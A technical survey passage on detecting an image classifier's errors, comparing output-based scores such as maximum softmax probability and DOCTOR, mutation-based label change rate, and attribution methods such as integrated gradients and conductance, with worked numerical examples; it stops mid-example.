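# Black-box and white-box methods for catching an image classifier's errors, and whether they can be combined

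## What an error detector does, and what black-box and white-box mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog and fox, or the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a prediction from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled examples. An error detector is a score, or a small extra classifier, that estimates whether a given prediction is wrong. It helps decide whether to accept the prediction or hand the image to a person or a slower model, as *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) describes. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's "reject option" in early work on pattern recognition.

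Black-box detectors use the network's outputs, or how stable those outputs are under small changes. White-box detectors use the network's internal computations. Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, compared one detector of each kind and reported that combining them worked best. How well that result generalizes depends on when a second signal adds information rather than repeating the first.

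The word "robustness" in that title has an unusual sense. One of the classifiers that Wu and colleagues used was right on 93.0% of its test images. With a detector attached, it still gets the other 7% wrong, but fewer of those mistakes reach users because the system discards predictions that look suspect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reserves "robustness" for preventing errors and treats detecting the remaining errors as a separate task. An imperfect detector also discards some correct predictions, a drawback that prevention doesn't have.

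### Confidence scores from one image

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the prediction. Suppose an image gets logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, then divides each of these by their sum, 77.4, to get 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

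The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, 0.705. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Here it is 0.71, on a scale from 0 (everything on one class) to ln 3, about 1.10 (an even split). The margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 1.0. A low MSP, a low margin or a high entropy is a reason to suspect an error.

Now raise only the fox logit, from 1.0 to 3.0. The margin stays at 1.0, but the MSP falls to 0.576 and the entropy rises to 0.98. So the measures can disagree about which of two images is the more doubtful, even though they all come from the same few numbers. (With only two classes they cannot: MSP and entropy then depend on the margin alone.)

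An MSP of 0.705 means a 70% chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. An error detector can work without calibration, but its scores must rank correct predictions above errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, a 2025 paper on malware classifiers, gives an extreme example of calibration without useful ranking. If every prediction is assigned the average accuracy of the test set, the measured calibration is perfect, but the score cannot distinguish errors from correct predictions.

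Rounding can affect even the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the usual 32-bit precision, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, so the order among them is lost. For one large classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, moving to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC (a detection score explained below) from 0.86 to 0.95. Beating a carelessly computed MSP is therefore weak evidence for a rival method.

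### Scoring a detector on ten predictions

The table shows ten invented predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Three are wrong.

| Prediction | MSP | Outcome | Coverage if accepted down to here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | correct | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.91 | correct | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | correct | 0.5 | 0.20 |
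| 6 | 0.80 | correct | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.74 | correct | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.58 | correct | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 |

With the threshold at 0.70, the system accepts the first seven predictions. Coverage, the share of predictions accepted, is 70%. Selective risk, the error rate among those accepted, is one in seven, or 14%. Recall on correct predictions is 6/7, because the system keeps six of the seven correct ones, and recall on wrong predictions is 2/3, because it catches two of the three errors. A stricter threshold raises recall on wrong predictions but lowers it on correct ones. Wu and colleagues set their threshold where the two recalls are close.

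AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The error in row 10 looks more suspect than all seven correct predictions, the error in row 8 looks more suspect than six of them, and the error in row 3 looks more suspect than two. The wrong prediction therefore looks more suspect in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

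Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is the average of the last column, 0.187 here, and lower is better. This area measures what a user cares about, errors that slip through, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the detector ranks errors. Suppose a second classifier makes one mistake in ten instead of three, and that mistake has the third-highest confidence. Its MSP is a very poor detector, since seven of the nine correct predictions have lower confidence than the error (an AUROC of 0.22). Yet its area is 0.143, better than 0.187, because the classifier makes fewer errors.

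Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting the area that a perfect detector, which ranks every error last, would get on the same predictions. The remainder is called the excess area. The perfect area is 0.065 for the first classifier and 0.010 for the second, which leaves 0.122 and 0.133, so the better detector now has the lower score. For a large test set and an error rate r, the perfect area is roughly r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Geifman and colleagues calculated a perfect area of 0.048 for a classifier with an error rate of about 0.29 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. At an error rate of 0.05 the formula gives 0.0013, so the raw areas of two perfect detectors can differ by a factor of more than thirty.

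The correction is only partial, though. Slide the second classifier's single error from third place to fifth. Its AUROC is now 0.44, still worse than guessing, but its excess area drops to 0.075 and beats the first classifier comfortably. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, blame the heavy weight that the area puts on confident errors. In the table, the error in row 3 raises the risk in every row below it and accounts for 77% of the raw area, against 5% for the error in row 10. In a CIFAR-10 example, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident "errors" were often ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so part of what the measure punishes is bad labelling. Their alternative, with a for accuracy, is

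(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

which equals half the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or a wrong one outranks a correct one. It changed the top three among 13 detection scores on five of six datasets.

Most of this trouble goes away when all the detectors compared work on one frozen classifier. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when accuracy is equal, one detector is at least as good as another at every point of the ROC curve if and only if it is at least as good at every point of the risk-coverage curve. The summary numbers can then disagree about which detector is better only if the detectors' curves cross. Comparisons across classifiers of different accuracy deserve more suspicion.

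### What a detector may see

Detectors differ in the access they need, and access comes in steps.

1. The final label. A single answer of "cat" offers nothing to rank by.
2. The probabilities. These give MSP and entropy, and the margin too, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities.
3. Repeated queries with altered images. The detector turns or blurs the picture slightly, runs the network again and checks whether the answer moves. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use six such alterations, each costing one more run. Counting changed labels needs no probabilities at all.
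4. Gradients, which tell how much an output would change if each pixel changed a little. With them a detector can choose the alteration instead of trying a stock one.
5. Internal activations, the values that the layers compute for the image.
6. Permission to alter the weights and run the changed network.

Authors draw the line between black-box and white-box at different places on this ladder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as submitting inputs and analysing outputs, and white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain. It counts a language model's output probabilities as "grey-box". *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues) presents an error detector that uses only the probabilities, and calls that access "totally black box". When the detector may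 use gradients, the paper calls the access "partially black box". The US standards institute NIST (2025) applies the terms to attackers, and assumes a white-box attacker also knows the training data.

A second ambiguity, in the term "black box", matters more here. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) separates two senses: a function too complicated for anyone to understand, and one whose owner keeps it secret. In error detection, there is a similar distinction between what a method is allowed to see and whether it tries to interpret what it sees. The black-box method in the 2019 comparison is the label change rate, which Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018). It is the fraction of slightly damaged copies of the network, or mutants, that label an image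 differently from the original. Wang and colleagues make the mutants by adding noise to weights, shuffling them, swapping neurons or inverting their activation. This requires the deepest access on the list, which a customer who reaches a classifier over the internet doesn't have. Wu and colleagues can call the method black-box only because it doesn't interpret what any part of the network is doing.

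Conversely, a detector may need access to the classifier's internals without interpreting them. For example, it may measure how far the classifier's internal values for an image lie from those for typical training images. It is best to use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the evidence a method uses (outputs and their stability, or internal workings) and to state the access it needs separately.

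### Four kinds of troublesome image

An ordinary image comes from the same source as the training images, and the network gets some of these wrong. If an image comes from an unknown class, every answer the network can give is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears and receives an image of a meerkat or a house number.

A corrupted image shows a known class through noise, blur or odd lighting, and the classifier may well still label it correctly. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports error rates for one ImageNet classifier that range from 24.7% under mild brightness changes to 93.0% under heavy impulse noise. A detector that only recognised heavy noise would score well on a mixture of the two, even if it could not pick out the errors within either. Lastly, an adversarial image is one that an attacker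 has altered, often imperceptibly, to change the prediction. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) observes that research has traditionally treated such errors separately from unintentional ones. Wang and colleagues, however, count ordinary misclassified test images as adversarial, so readers need to check what a claim to detect "adversarial samples" covers.

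These distinctions matter because a detector that is good at catching one kind of error is not necessarily good at catching another. Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with a detector based on distances between internal features, using a classifier of house-number digits. On ordinary digits, MSP did better, with a risk-coverage area (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) of 4.0 against 5.2. When the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, the feature-distance detector scored 48.8 and MSP scored 52.7. Across their benchmark, methods designed for unknown classes led mainly when the new class was far from anything in training, and softmax scores were at or near the top almost everywhere else.

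Attacks produce a larger reversal. Kalita and Singh found that stability under small image changes was worse than MSP at detecting ordinary errors, by 0.057 in AUROC for one family of networks. But when the task was to tell attacked images from clean ones, stability reached 0.83 and MSP only 0.37. MSP fell below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to get more confident predictions than the clean ones.

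Choosing a different classifier can also improve one kind of detection and worsen another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 in two ways. The version trained on images spliced together from different pictures was better at flagging handwritten digits, which belong to none of its classes, but worse at ranking its own errors. Li and colleagues conclude that a system should use two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the image is of a known kind and one for whether to trust the label.

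### What is in dispute

One view is that a classifier's outputs are enough to detect its errors. Training already pushes a network to gather whatever distinguishes the classes into its logits. Simple scores have also performed well, and no method that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range of images.

The opposing view is that a classifier's internal values contain information about its errors that its outputs lack. MSP reduces hundreds of these values to one number, and Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the values can shift in almost any direction without changing that number. In principle, a detector with full access can do no worse than MSP, since it could always compute MSP and ignore the rest. But it has to learn from examples of errors, and a good classifier makes few. Gogulapati's classifier made 76 errors on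 the 1,000 images set aside for fitting the combined detectors.

The remaining position is that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Wu and colleagues expected this because their two methods approach the network so differently. But that difference is not enough, because a second signal helps only if it tends to separate wrong from correct predictions among those the first signal rates the same.

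## The black-box case: confidence in the output and stability under small changes

A company that rents an image classifier over the internet can see its outputs but can't inspect the network. If those outputs include probabilities, the company can still use MSP to decide which predictions to hold back. Granese and colleagues faced similar limits when they tested DOCTOR, their output-based detector, on ready-made classifiers of film and product reviews. They had only the softmax outputs, so they could compare DOCTOR only with MSP. Their other comparison methods needed information they lacked, such as gradients or the original training data.

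MSP also takes very little extra work. The classifier already computes the score, and the detector needs no training and uses labelled images only to choose the threshold. The same rule works on any classifier that ends in a softmax, whereas the designer of a white-box detector has to choose which layer to look at and how to read it, and may have to choose again for the next network.

Kalita and Singh applied MSP unchanged to several families of classifier. Its AUROC was 0.876 for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and 0.891 for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. It was 0.920 for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 0.865 for a mixed set of thirteen classifiers. The families were not all tested on the same datasets, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but MSP ordered predictions usefully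 in each.

There is also a theoretical argument for MSP. Granese and colleagues show that the best possible detector ranks images by the true probability of error given the image. If the network's probabilities were exactly right for every image, that probability would be 1 − MSP, and no other score could do better, whether it used the network's outputs or its internal values. A cat picture with an MSP of 0.705 would have a 29.5% chance of being misclassified, whatever the network's internal values were. A white-box detector can therefore improve on MSP only where the network's probabilities are wrong.

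Real classifiers' probabilities are often wrong. Gogulapati's classifier had an average MSP of 0.981 on 1,000 images but got 92.4% of them right. Overconfidence alone doesn't hurt a detector, because it only has to rank the images correctly by how likely they are to be misclassified. A second signal can help only where that ranking is wrong.

### How MSP has fared in large comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues ran the comparison that later work most often cites. They used six datasets, from house numbers to wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. They compared MSP with other detectors, including three that require extra training. ConfidNet is an added network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier to also learn a score for abstaining, and a method by DeVries and Taylor learns a confidence score during training. The table gives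 the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, on ordinary test images with a convolutional classifier, where lower is better.

| Score | Wildlife | ImageNet subset | Tissue | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
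| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |
| MSP averaged over dropout | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |

MSP's advantage is that it rarely fails badly, though it isn't the best method on every dataset. All three trained detectors beat it slightly on CIFAR-10, and two of them cut the area by half or more on tissue. The tissue results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs. But the same detectors did far worse on the wildlife photographs, and nobody would have known in advance which detector suited which dataset.

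The last row shows a version of MSP that averages the probabilities over 50 runs, each with random units of the network switched off (dropout). It beat plain MSP on all six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues count both among the softmax baselines that no published method beat overall. But a customer who rents a closed model can't switch off its units, so they can use only the method in the top row.

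Dropout averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, which complicates the comparison with ConfidNet. The original ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this with AUROC. But dropout averaging had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve on both datasets, because the classifier made fewer errors.

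Some of the more recent support for MSP is second-hand. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) repeats the earlier finding that MSP is the best score across many datasets and architectures, and Shin and Kim cite earlier evaluations for their claim that no score computed from the logits consistently beats it. Kalita and Singh took new measurements across 48 runs with convolutional networks on four datasets, in which MSP averaged 0.876, the margin 0.874 and entropy 0.870. Two other scores that use only the logits did much worse: the largest raw logit reached 0.804, and the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) reached 0.784.

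This may be because the largest logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which may be unrelated to how far the top class's logit exceeds the others. For example, adding 5 to every logit raises both scores by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Although MSP is hard to beat, it does not always perform well. In the same runs, its AUROC was 0.950 on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, but only 0.778 on retinal scans. Confidence scores are particularly weak at catching confident mistakes. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, about 15 in 600 were wrong, and the margin separated these from the correct ones with an AUROC of just 0.773. Shin and Kim designed their detector for these errors, since a deployed system accepts confident predictions automatically. Kalita and Singh also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues on medical images under distribution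 shift, in which no single confidence score was best across settings.

A user with a closed model can sometimes improve on MSP by sending several versions of the same image. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. This raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but only matched MSP in the mixed set of thirteen networks.

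### DOCTOR: using all the probabilities

MSP ignores every probability except the largest. Granese and colleagues designed DOCTOR to use the rest. Write p(y) for the probability that the classifier gives class y, and let

g = Σ p(y)²

The main version of DOCTOR, called D-alpha, rejects a prediction when

(1 − g) / g > γ

where γ is a threshold that the user picks. The quantity 1 − g has a simple meaning. Suppose the true label really followed the classifier's probabilities, and someone guessed it by drawing a label at random from those same probabilities. Then 1 − g is the chance that the guess is wrong. A second version, D-beta, uses the top probability alone and rejects when

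(1 − MSP) / MSP > γ

For the cat picture with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, g is 0.497 + 0.068 + 0.001 = 0.566. The D-alpha ratio is 0.434/0.566, or 0.77, and the D-beta ratio is 0.295/0.705, or 0.42.

D-beta ranks images exactly as MSP does, because its ratio rises whenever MSP falls. D-alpha's ranking can differ, but not by much. Granese and colleagues prove that g always lies between MSP² and MSP. The limits are tighter for confident predictions, because the other probabilities add up to 1 − MSP and their squares add up to at most (1 − MSP)². At an MSP of 0.99, g must lie between 0.9801 and 0.9802. Most predictions of an accurate network are in that region, where D-alpha is practically a function of MSP.

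At lower confidence, MSP and D-alpha can disagree. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. MSP ranks the first as more suspect because its top probability is lower. But g is 0.52 for the first and 0.46 for the second, so D-alpha ranks the second as more suspect. It treats doubt spread over several classes as worse than doubt between two. With only two classes in total, D-alpha ranks images exactly as MSP does.

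The measured differences are correspondingly small. Granese and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.0% for D-alpha and 93.8% for MSP on CIFAR-10, 87.0% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100, and a tie on two other image datasets. Kalita and Singh tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and got 0.836 for DOCTOR and 0.835 for MSP.

Some larger gaps in the DOCTOR paper look like measurement errors. D-beta produces the same ranking as MSP, so their AUROCs should be identical, but on fashion reviews D-beta scores 89.7% and MSP 87.4%. D-alpha also scores 89.7% there, so its apparent improvement over MSP may not be real. On CIFAR-10 the discrepancy is reversed, with D-beta at 68.5% and MSP at 93.8%. The paper also reports a two-class simulation in which D-alpha reaches 78% and MSP 70%, and attributes the gap to information that MSP discards. But MSP discards no information when there are only two classes, because the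 larger probability determines the other.

The likely cause, found in the paper's appendix, is that Granese and colleagues computed AUROC from a grid of evenly spaced thresholds. The result depends heavily on how fine the grid is. On CIFAR-10, MSP scored 75.7% with 10 thresholds and 93.9% with 10,000. When many confident predictions fall between two neighbouring thresholds, the calculation loses their order.

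The methods so far need only the probabilities. In the partially black-box setting, where gradients are also available, DOCTOR moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the ratio (1 − g)/g, then scores the altered image. This helped more than the sum of squares did. On CIFAR-10, D-alpha's AUROC rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, and the share of correct predictions it rejects at the threshold that catches 95% of errors fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. On CIFAR-100, that share fell from 40.6% to 35.7%.

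These gains may be slightly overstated, because Granese and colleagues had no separate validation images. They tried many step sizes and reported settings that did well on average over the test datasets. The better version of DOCTOR also needs gradients, which someone renting a classifier usually can't get, so the customers who most need a black-box method usually can't use it.

### Mutation testing and the label change rate

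The gradient step already goes beyond reading one set of outputs, since the score comes from a slightly altered version of the user's image. Stability methods rely entirely on such changes, altering the image slightly and checking whether the predicted label stays the same.

The version in the 2019 comparison changes the network. Mutation testing comes from software engineering, where programmers plant small faults in copies of a program to see whether their tests catch them. Wang and colleagues turned this around and used the damaged copies to judge an input. They make these mutants in four ways:

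- Gaussian fuzzing picks individual weights and replaces each with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the mean and spread of that layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling picks neurons, the units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, and shuffles the weights within each one.
- Neuron switching picks neurons in the same layer and exchanges their weights.
- Neuron activation inversion picks neurons and multiplies their weights by −1.

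The mutation rate is the share of weights or neurons that the procedure alters. Wang and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and a larger one for CIFAR-10. The digit network has 236 neurons, so inversion at the rates they used (1%, 3% and 5%) affects 3 to 12 of them. The CIFAR-10 network has 7,914 neurons, and inversion at rates of 0.3% to 0.7% affects 24 to 56.

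Some mutants are so badly damaged that they would change the label of nearly every image, which gives no information about any particular image. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a mutant only if its accuracy on the test data is at least 90% of the original network's. The CIFAR-10 network classified 90.5% of test images correctly, so its mutants have to reach about 81.5%. Checking this requires labelled images. Wang and colleagues collected 500 mutants that passed for each setting.

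An image's LCR is the fraction of mutants that label it differently from the original network. Suppose the original network labels a picture "cat". Of ten mutants, six also label it "cat", three label it "dog" and one labels it "fox". Four differ from the original, so the LCR is 4/10 = 0.4. The LCR doesn't depend on which other labels the mutants give or on the true label. If the picture shows a dog and all ten mutants label it "cat", the LCR is 0 and doesn't reveal the error.

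### Why errors should have a high LCR

Suppose an image has logits of 4.0 for cat and 3.0 for dog. A mutant of the network that lowers the cat logit by 0.7 and raises the dog logit by 0.5 gives 3.3 and 3.5, so the label changes to dog. The same shift applied to an image with logits of 9.0 and 3.0 gives 8.3 and 3.5, and the label remains cat. The decision boundary between cat and dog is the set of images for which the two logits are equal. Mutating the network moves this boundary slightly, so only images close to it change labels.

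Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial images are close to the boundary because most attacks are designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they stop soon after crossing it. Ordinary errors don't come from attacks, so applying the argument to them requires a further assumption, that a network mostly goes wrong on borderline images. That is plausible, but it suggests that LCR will miss the same confident mistakes as MSP. It also raises the question of whether LCR measures anything that the margin doesn't.

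The table gives average LCRs with neuron activation inversion, at a mutation rate of 5% for the digits and 0.5% for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Wrongly labelled test images | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels at a time) | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| C&W (searches for a minimal change) | 27.7% | 34.0% |
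| Substitute model (attacks an imitation of the network) | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepFool (steps to the nearest boundary) | 50.3% | 47.7% |

Every kind of wrong prediction has a much higher average LCR than the correct ones. The ordinary errors, 171 for the digits and 951 for CIFAR-10, fit this pattern as well as the attacks do. But the boundary explanation doesn't fit every row. C&W searches for minimal changes, so its images should lie closest to the boundary, yet on the digits it has the lowest LCR of any attack. FGSM, which doesn't minimize its changes, has nearly twice that LCR.

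Larger mutations raise the LCR of all images but narrow the relative gap between wrongly and correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, wrongly labelled images had 8.2 times the LCR of correct ones at a mutation rate of 0.3%, and 5.5 times at 0.7%. Results also depend on the mutation operator. For wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images, inversion gave an AUROC of 0.919 and Gaussian fuzzing 0.915, while weight shuffling gave 0.876 and neuron switching 0.833. At a rate of 0.3%, neuron switching produced no usable CIFAR-10 mutants.

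Wang and colleagues didn't compare LCR with MSP. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached 0.937 in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments and 0.938 in Granese and colleagues' experiments. The studies used different networks, which made different errors, so the figures are only weak evidence that LCR may be no better than MSP at catching ordinary mistakes.

### Stopping early

Running 500 mutants on every image would be slow, and most images need fewer. If the first twenty mutants all change the label, the rest are unlikely to change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues therefore use a sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running score after each mutant and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

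The user sets a threshold h for the LCR and a small tolerance d around it. After n mutants, of which z changed the label, the test computes

R = [p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ], with p₁ = h − d and p₀ = h + d

R is the likelihood of the observed label changes if the true label change rate (LCR) were just below the threshold, divided by their likelihood if it were just above, so a small R suggests a high LCR. With both error rates set at 5%, as in the experiments, the test flags the image when R falls to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 and accepts it when R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19.

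On CIFAR-10, correctly classified images had an average LCR of 5.05%, with an upper confidence limit of 5.96%. In their most sensitive setting, Wang and colleagues use that limit as the threshold, with a tolerance of a tenth of its value, so p₁ is 0.0536 and p₀ is 0.0656. Each mutant that changes the label multiplies R by 0.818, and each one that keeps it multiplies R by about 1.013. Flagging an image therefore takes at least 15 changes, while clearing one takes 233 agreements in a row. Flagging an image with an LCR of 32%, the average for misclassified images, would take roughly 53 mutants. Because correct predictions generally take more mutants to test than wrong ones, the test is slow on most images when the classifier is usually right.

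In that setting, inversion caught 90.6% of the wrong CIFAR-10 predictions, averaged over the different kinds, but accepted only 74% of the correct ones. It used 86 mutants on average. If the same rates held for ordinary test images, the detector would catch 861 of the network's 950 errors on 10,000 images and also discard 2,353 correct predictions. Selective risk would fall from 9.5% to 1.3%, but coverage would fall to 68%, and nearly three out of four discarded predictions would be correct. Raising the threshold discards fewer correct predictions but lets more errors through.

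Once the mutants existed, Wang and colleagues could judge an image in under a tenth of a second, with each pass through a mutant taking less than a millisecond. Making the mutants is slower. Each acceptable inversion mutant for CIFAR-10 took about 16 seconds, so a set of 500 takes a little over two hours, but the owner can do this once and store the copies.

### How black-box is LCR?

The mutation operators change the network's weights, so LCR is black-box only in the sense that it doesn't interpret the network. It treats all neurons alike, doesn't measure how they respond to a particular image, and uses only the mutants' final labels.

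That is a reasonable distinction, but the practical arguments for black-box methods then don't apply to LCR. It doesn't work on a purchased model unless the seller supplies the mutants or runs them. It also has to be adjusted for each new network, since the suitable mutation rates for the two networks differed by a factor of up to ten. Anyone who can compute LCR could also inspect the internal values. Wu and colleagues' comparison of LCR with a white-box detector was therefore between two ways of using full access, and it can't show what a customer with a closed model is missing.

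Other stability tests need less. The table lists them by what they change.

| Stability test | What changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes across altered images | The image | Labels from repeated queries |
| Confidence changes across altered images | The image | Probabilities from repeated queries |
| DOCTOR's gradient step | The image | Gradients |
| Movement of the penultimate features across altered images | The image | Internal activations |
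| Averaging over dropout | Which units are active | Control over how the network runs |
| LCR | The weights | Reading and rewriting the weights |

Only the first two work with queries alone. The simplest of them predates LCR and comes from largely the same group. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) leave the network unchanged and make small random changes to the image. They measure the fraction of altered copies whose label differs from the original's, and apply the same kind of sequential test. The method needs only the label the classifier returns, so it works even when the supplier hides the probabilities that MSP requires.

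Their explanation also differs from the one for mutants. They suppose that misclassified images are scattered sparsely among images that the network gets right. A small random change to a misclassified image would then often produce one that the network gets right, while such a change to a correctly classified image would seldom produce one that it gets wrong.

On the digits, with 1,000 altered copies per image and the smallest changes, the label changed in 0.13% of the copies of correctly classified images and 3.68% of the copies of misclassified ones. With changes ten times as large, the figures were 6.31% and 14.47%, so small changes separate the two groups much better. The groups were harder to separate on CIFAR-10. About a quarter of the altered copies of correctly classified images changed label at one step size, compared with between 42% and 48% of the copies of misclassified images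 at every step size.

The later paper by Wang and colleagues includes this image-altering method as a baseline, which directly measures how much access to the weights helps. On CIFAR-10, mutants were clearly better against JSMA (AUROC 0.973 versus 0.875) and C&W (0.926 versus 0.839), but worse against FGSM and the substitute-model attack. On test images that the classifier mislabelled, there was almost no difference. Altering the image scored 0.915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.970 on the digits, and the best mutation operator scored 0.919 and 0.973.

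## The white-box case: which internal units produced the prediction

A stability test doesn't show which computations inside the network produced a label. For their white-box signal, Wu and colleagues used attribution, a family of methods that divide a prediction's score among the pixels or internal units that contributed to it.

### Dividing a score among pixels

If a classifier only multiplied each pixel by a fixed weight and added up the results, each pixel's contribution would be its weight times its value. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the nearest equivalent is the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel.

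The gradient at the finished image can be misleading, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x contributed nothing, even though increasing x from 0 produced the whole rise.

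Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, usually an all-black image, and brightens it in a straight line until it becomes the real image. The method adds up each pixel's effect along the way. For pixel i of an image x with baseline x′,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score to explain, such as the logit of the predicted class, and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives the full rise of 1. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

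A computer approximates the integral by summing over a limited number of images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′).

The straight path is partly a convention, and another reasonable method may divide the same score differently. For the output min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits all of the output to x₁, while a rival method from economics splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective. They also argued that theirs is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that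 later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new uniqueness results under different assumptions.

### Conductance: the share that flows through one unit

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. A pixel affects the logit by way of the units in a hidden layer. Its effect through one unit is its effect on that unit times the unit's effect on the logit. The conductance of a unit y adds this up over all pixels and the whole path:

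Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The notation in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) can be pictured as a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each unit in the layer. Each row adds up to that pixel's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to that unit's conductance. The row totals and the column totals have the same sum, so the conductances in any one layer, like the integrated gradients, add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the image. The conductance of a feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces, is the sum of the conductances of its units.

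A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

y₁ = relu(x₁), y₂ = relu(x₂ − 0.5), output = 2y₁ − y₂

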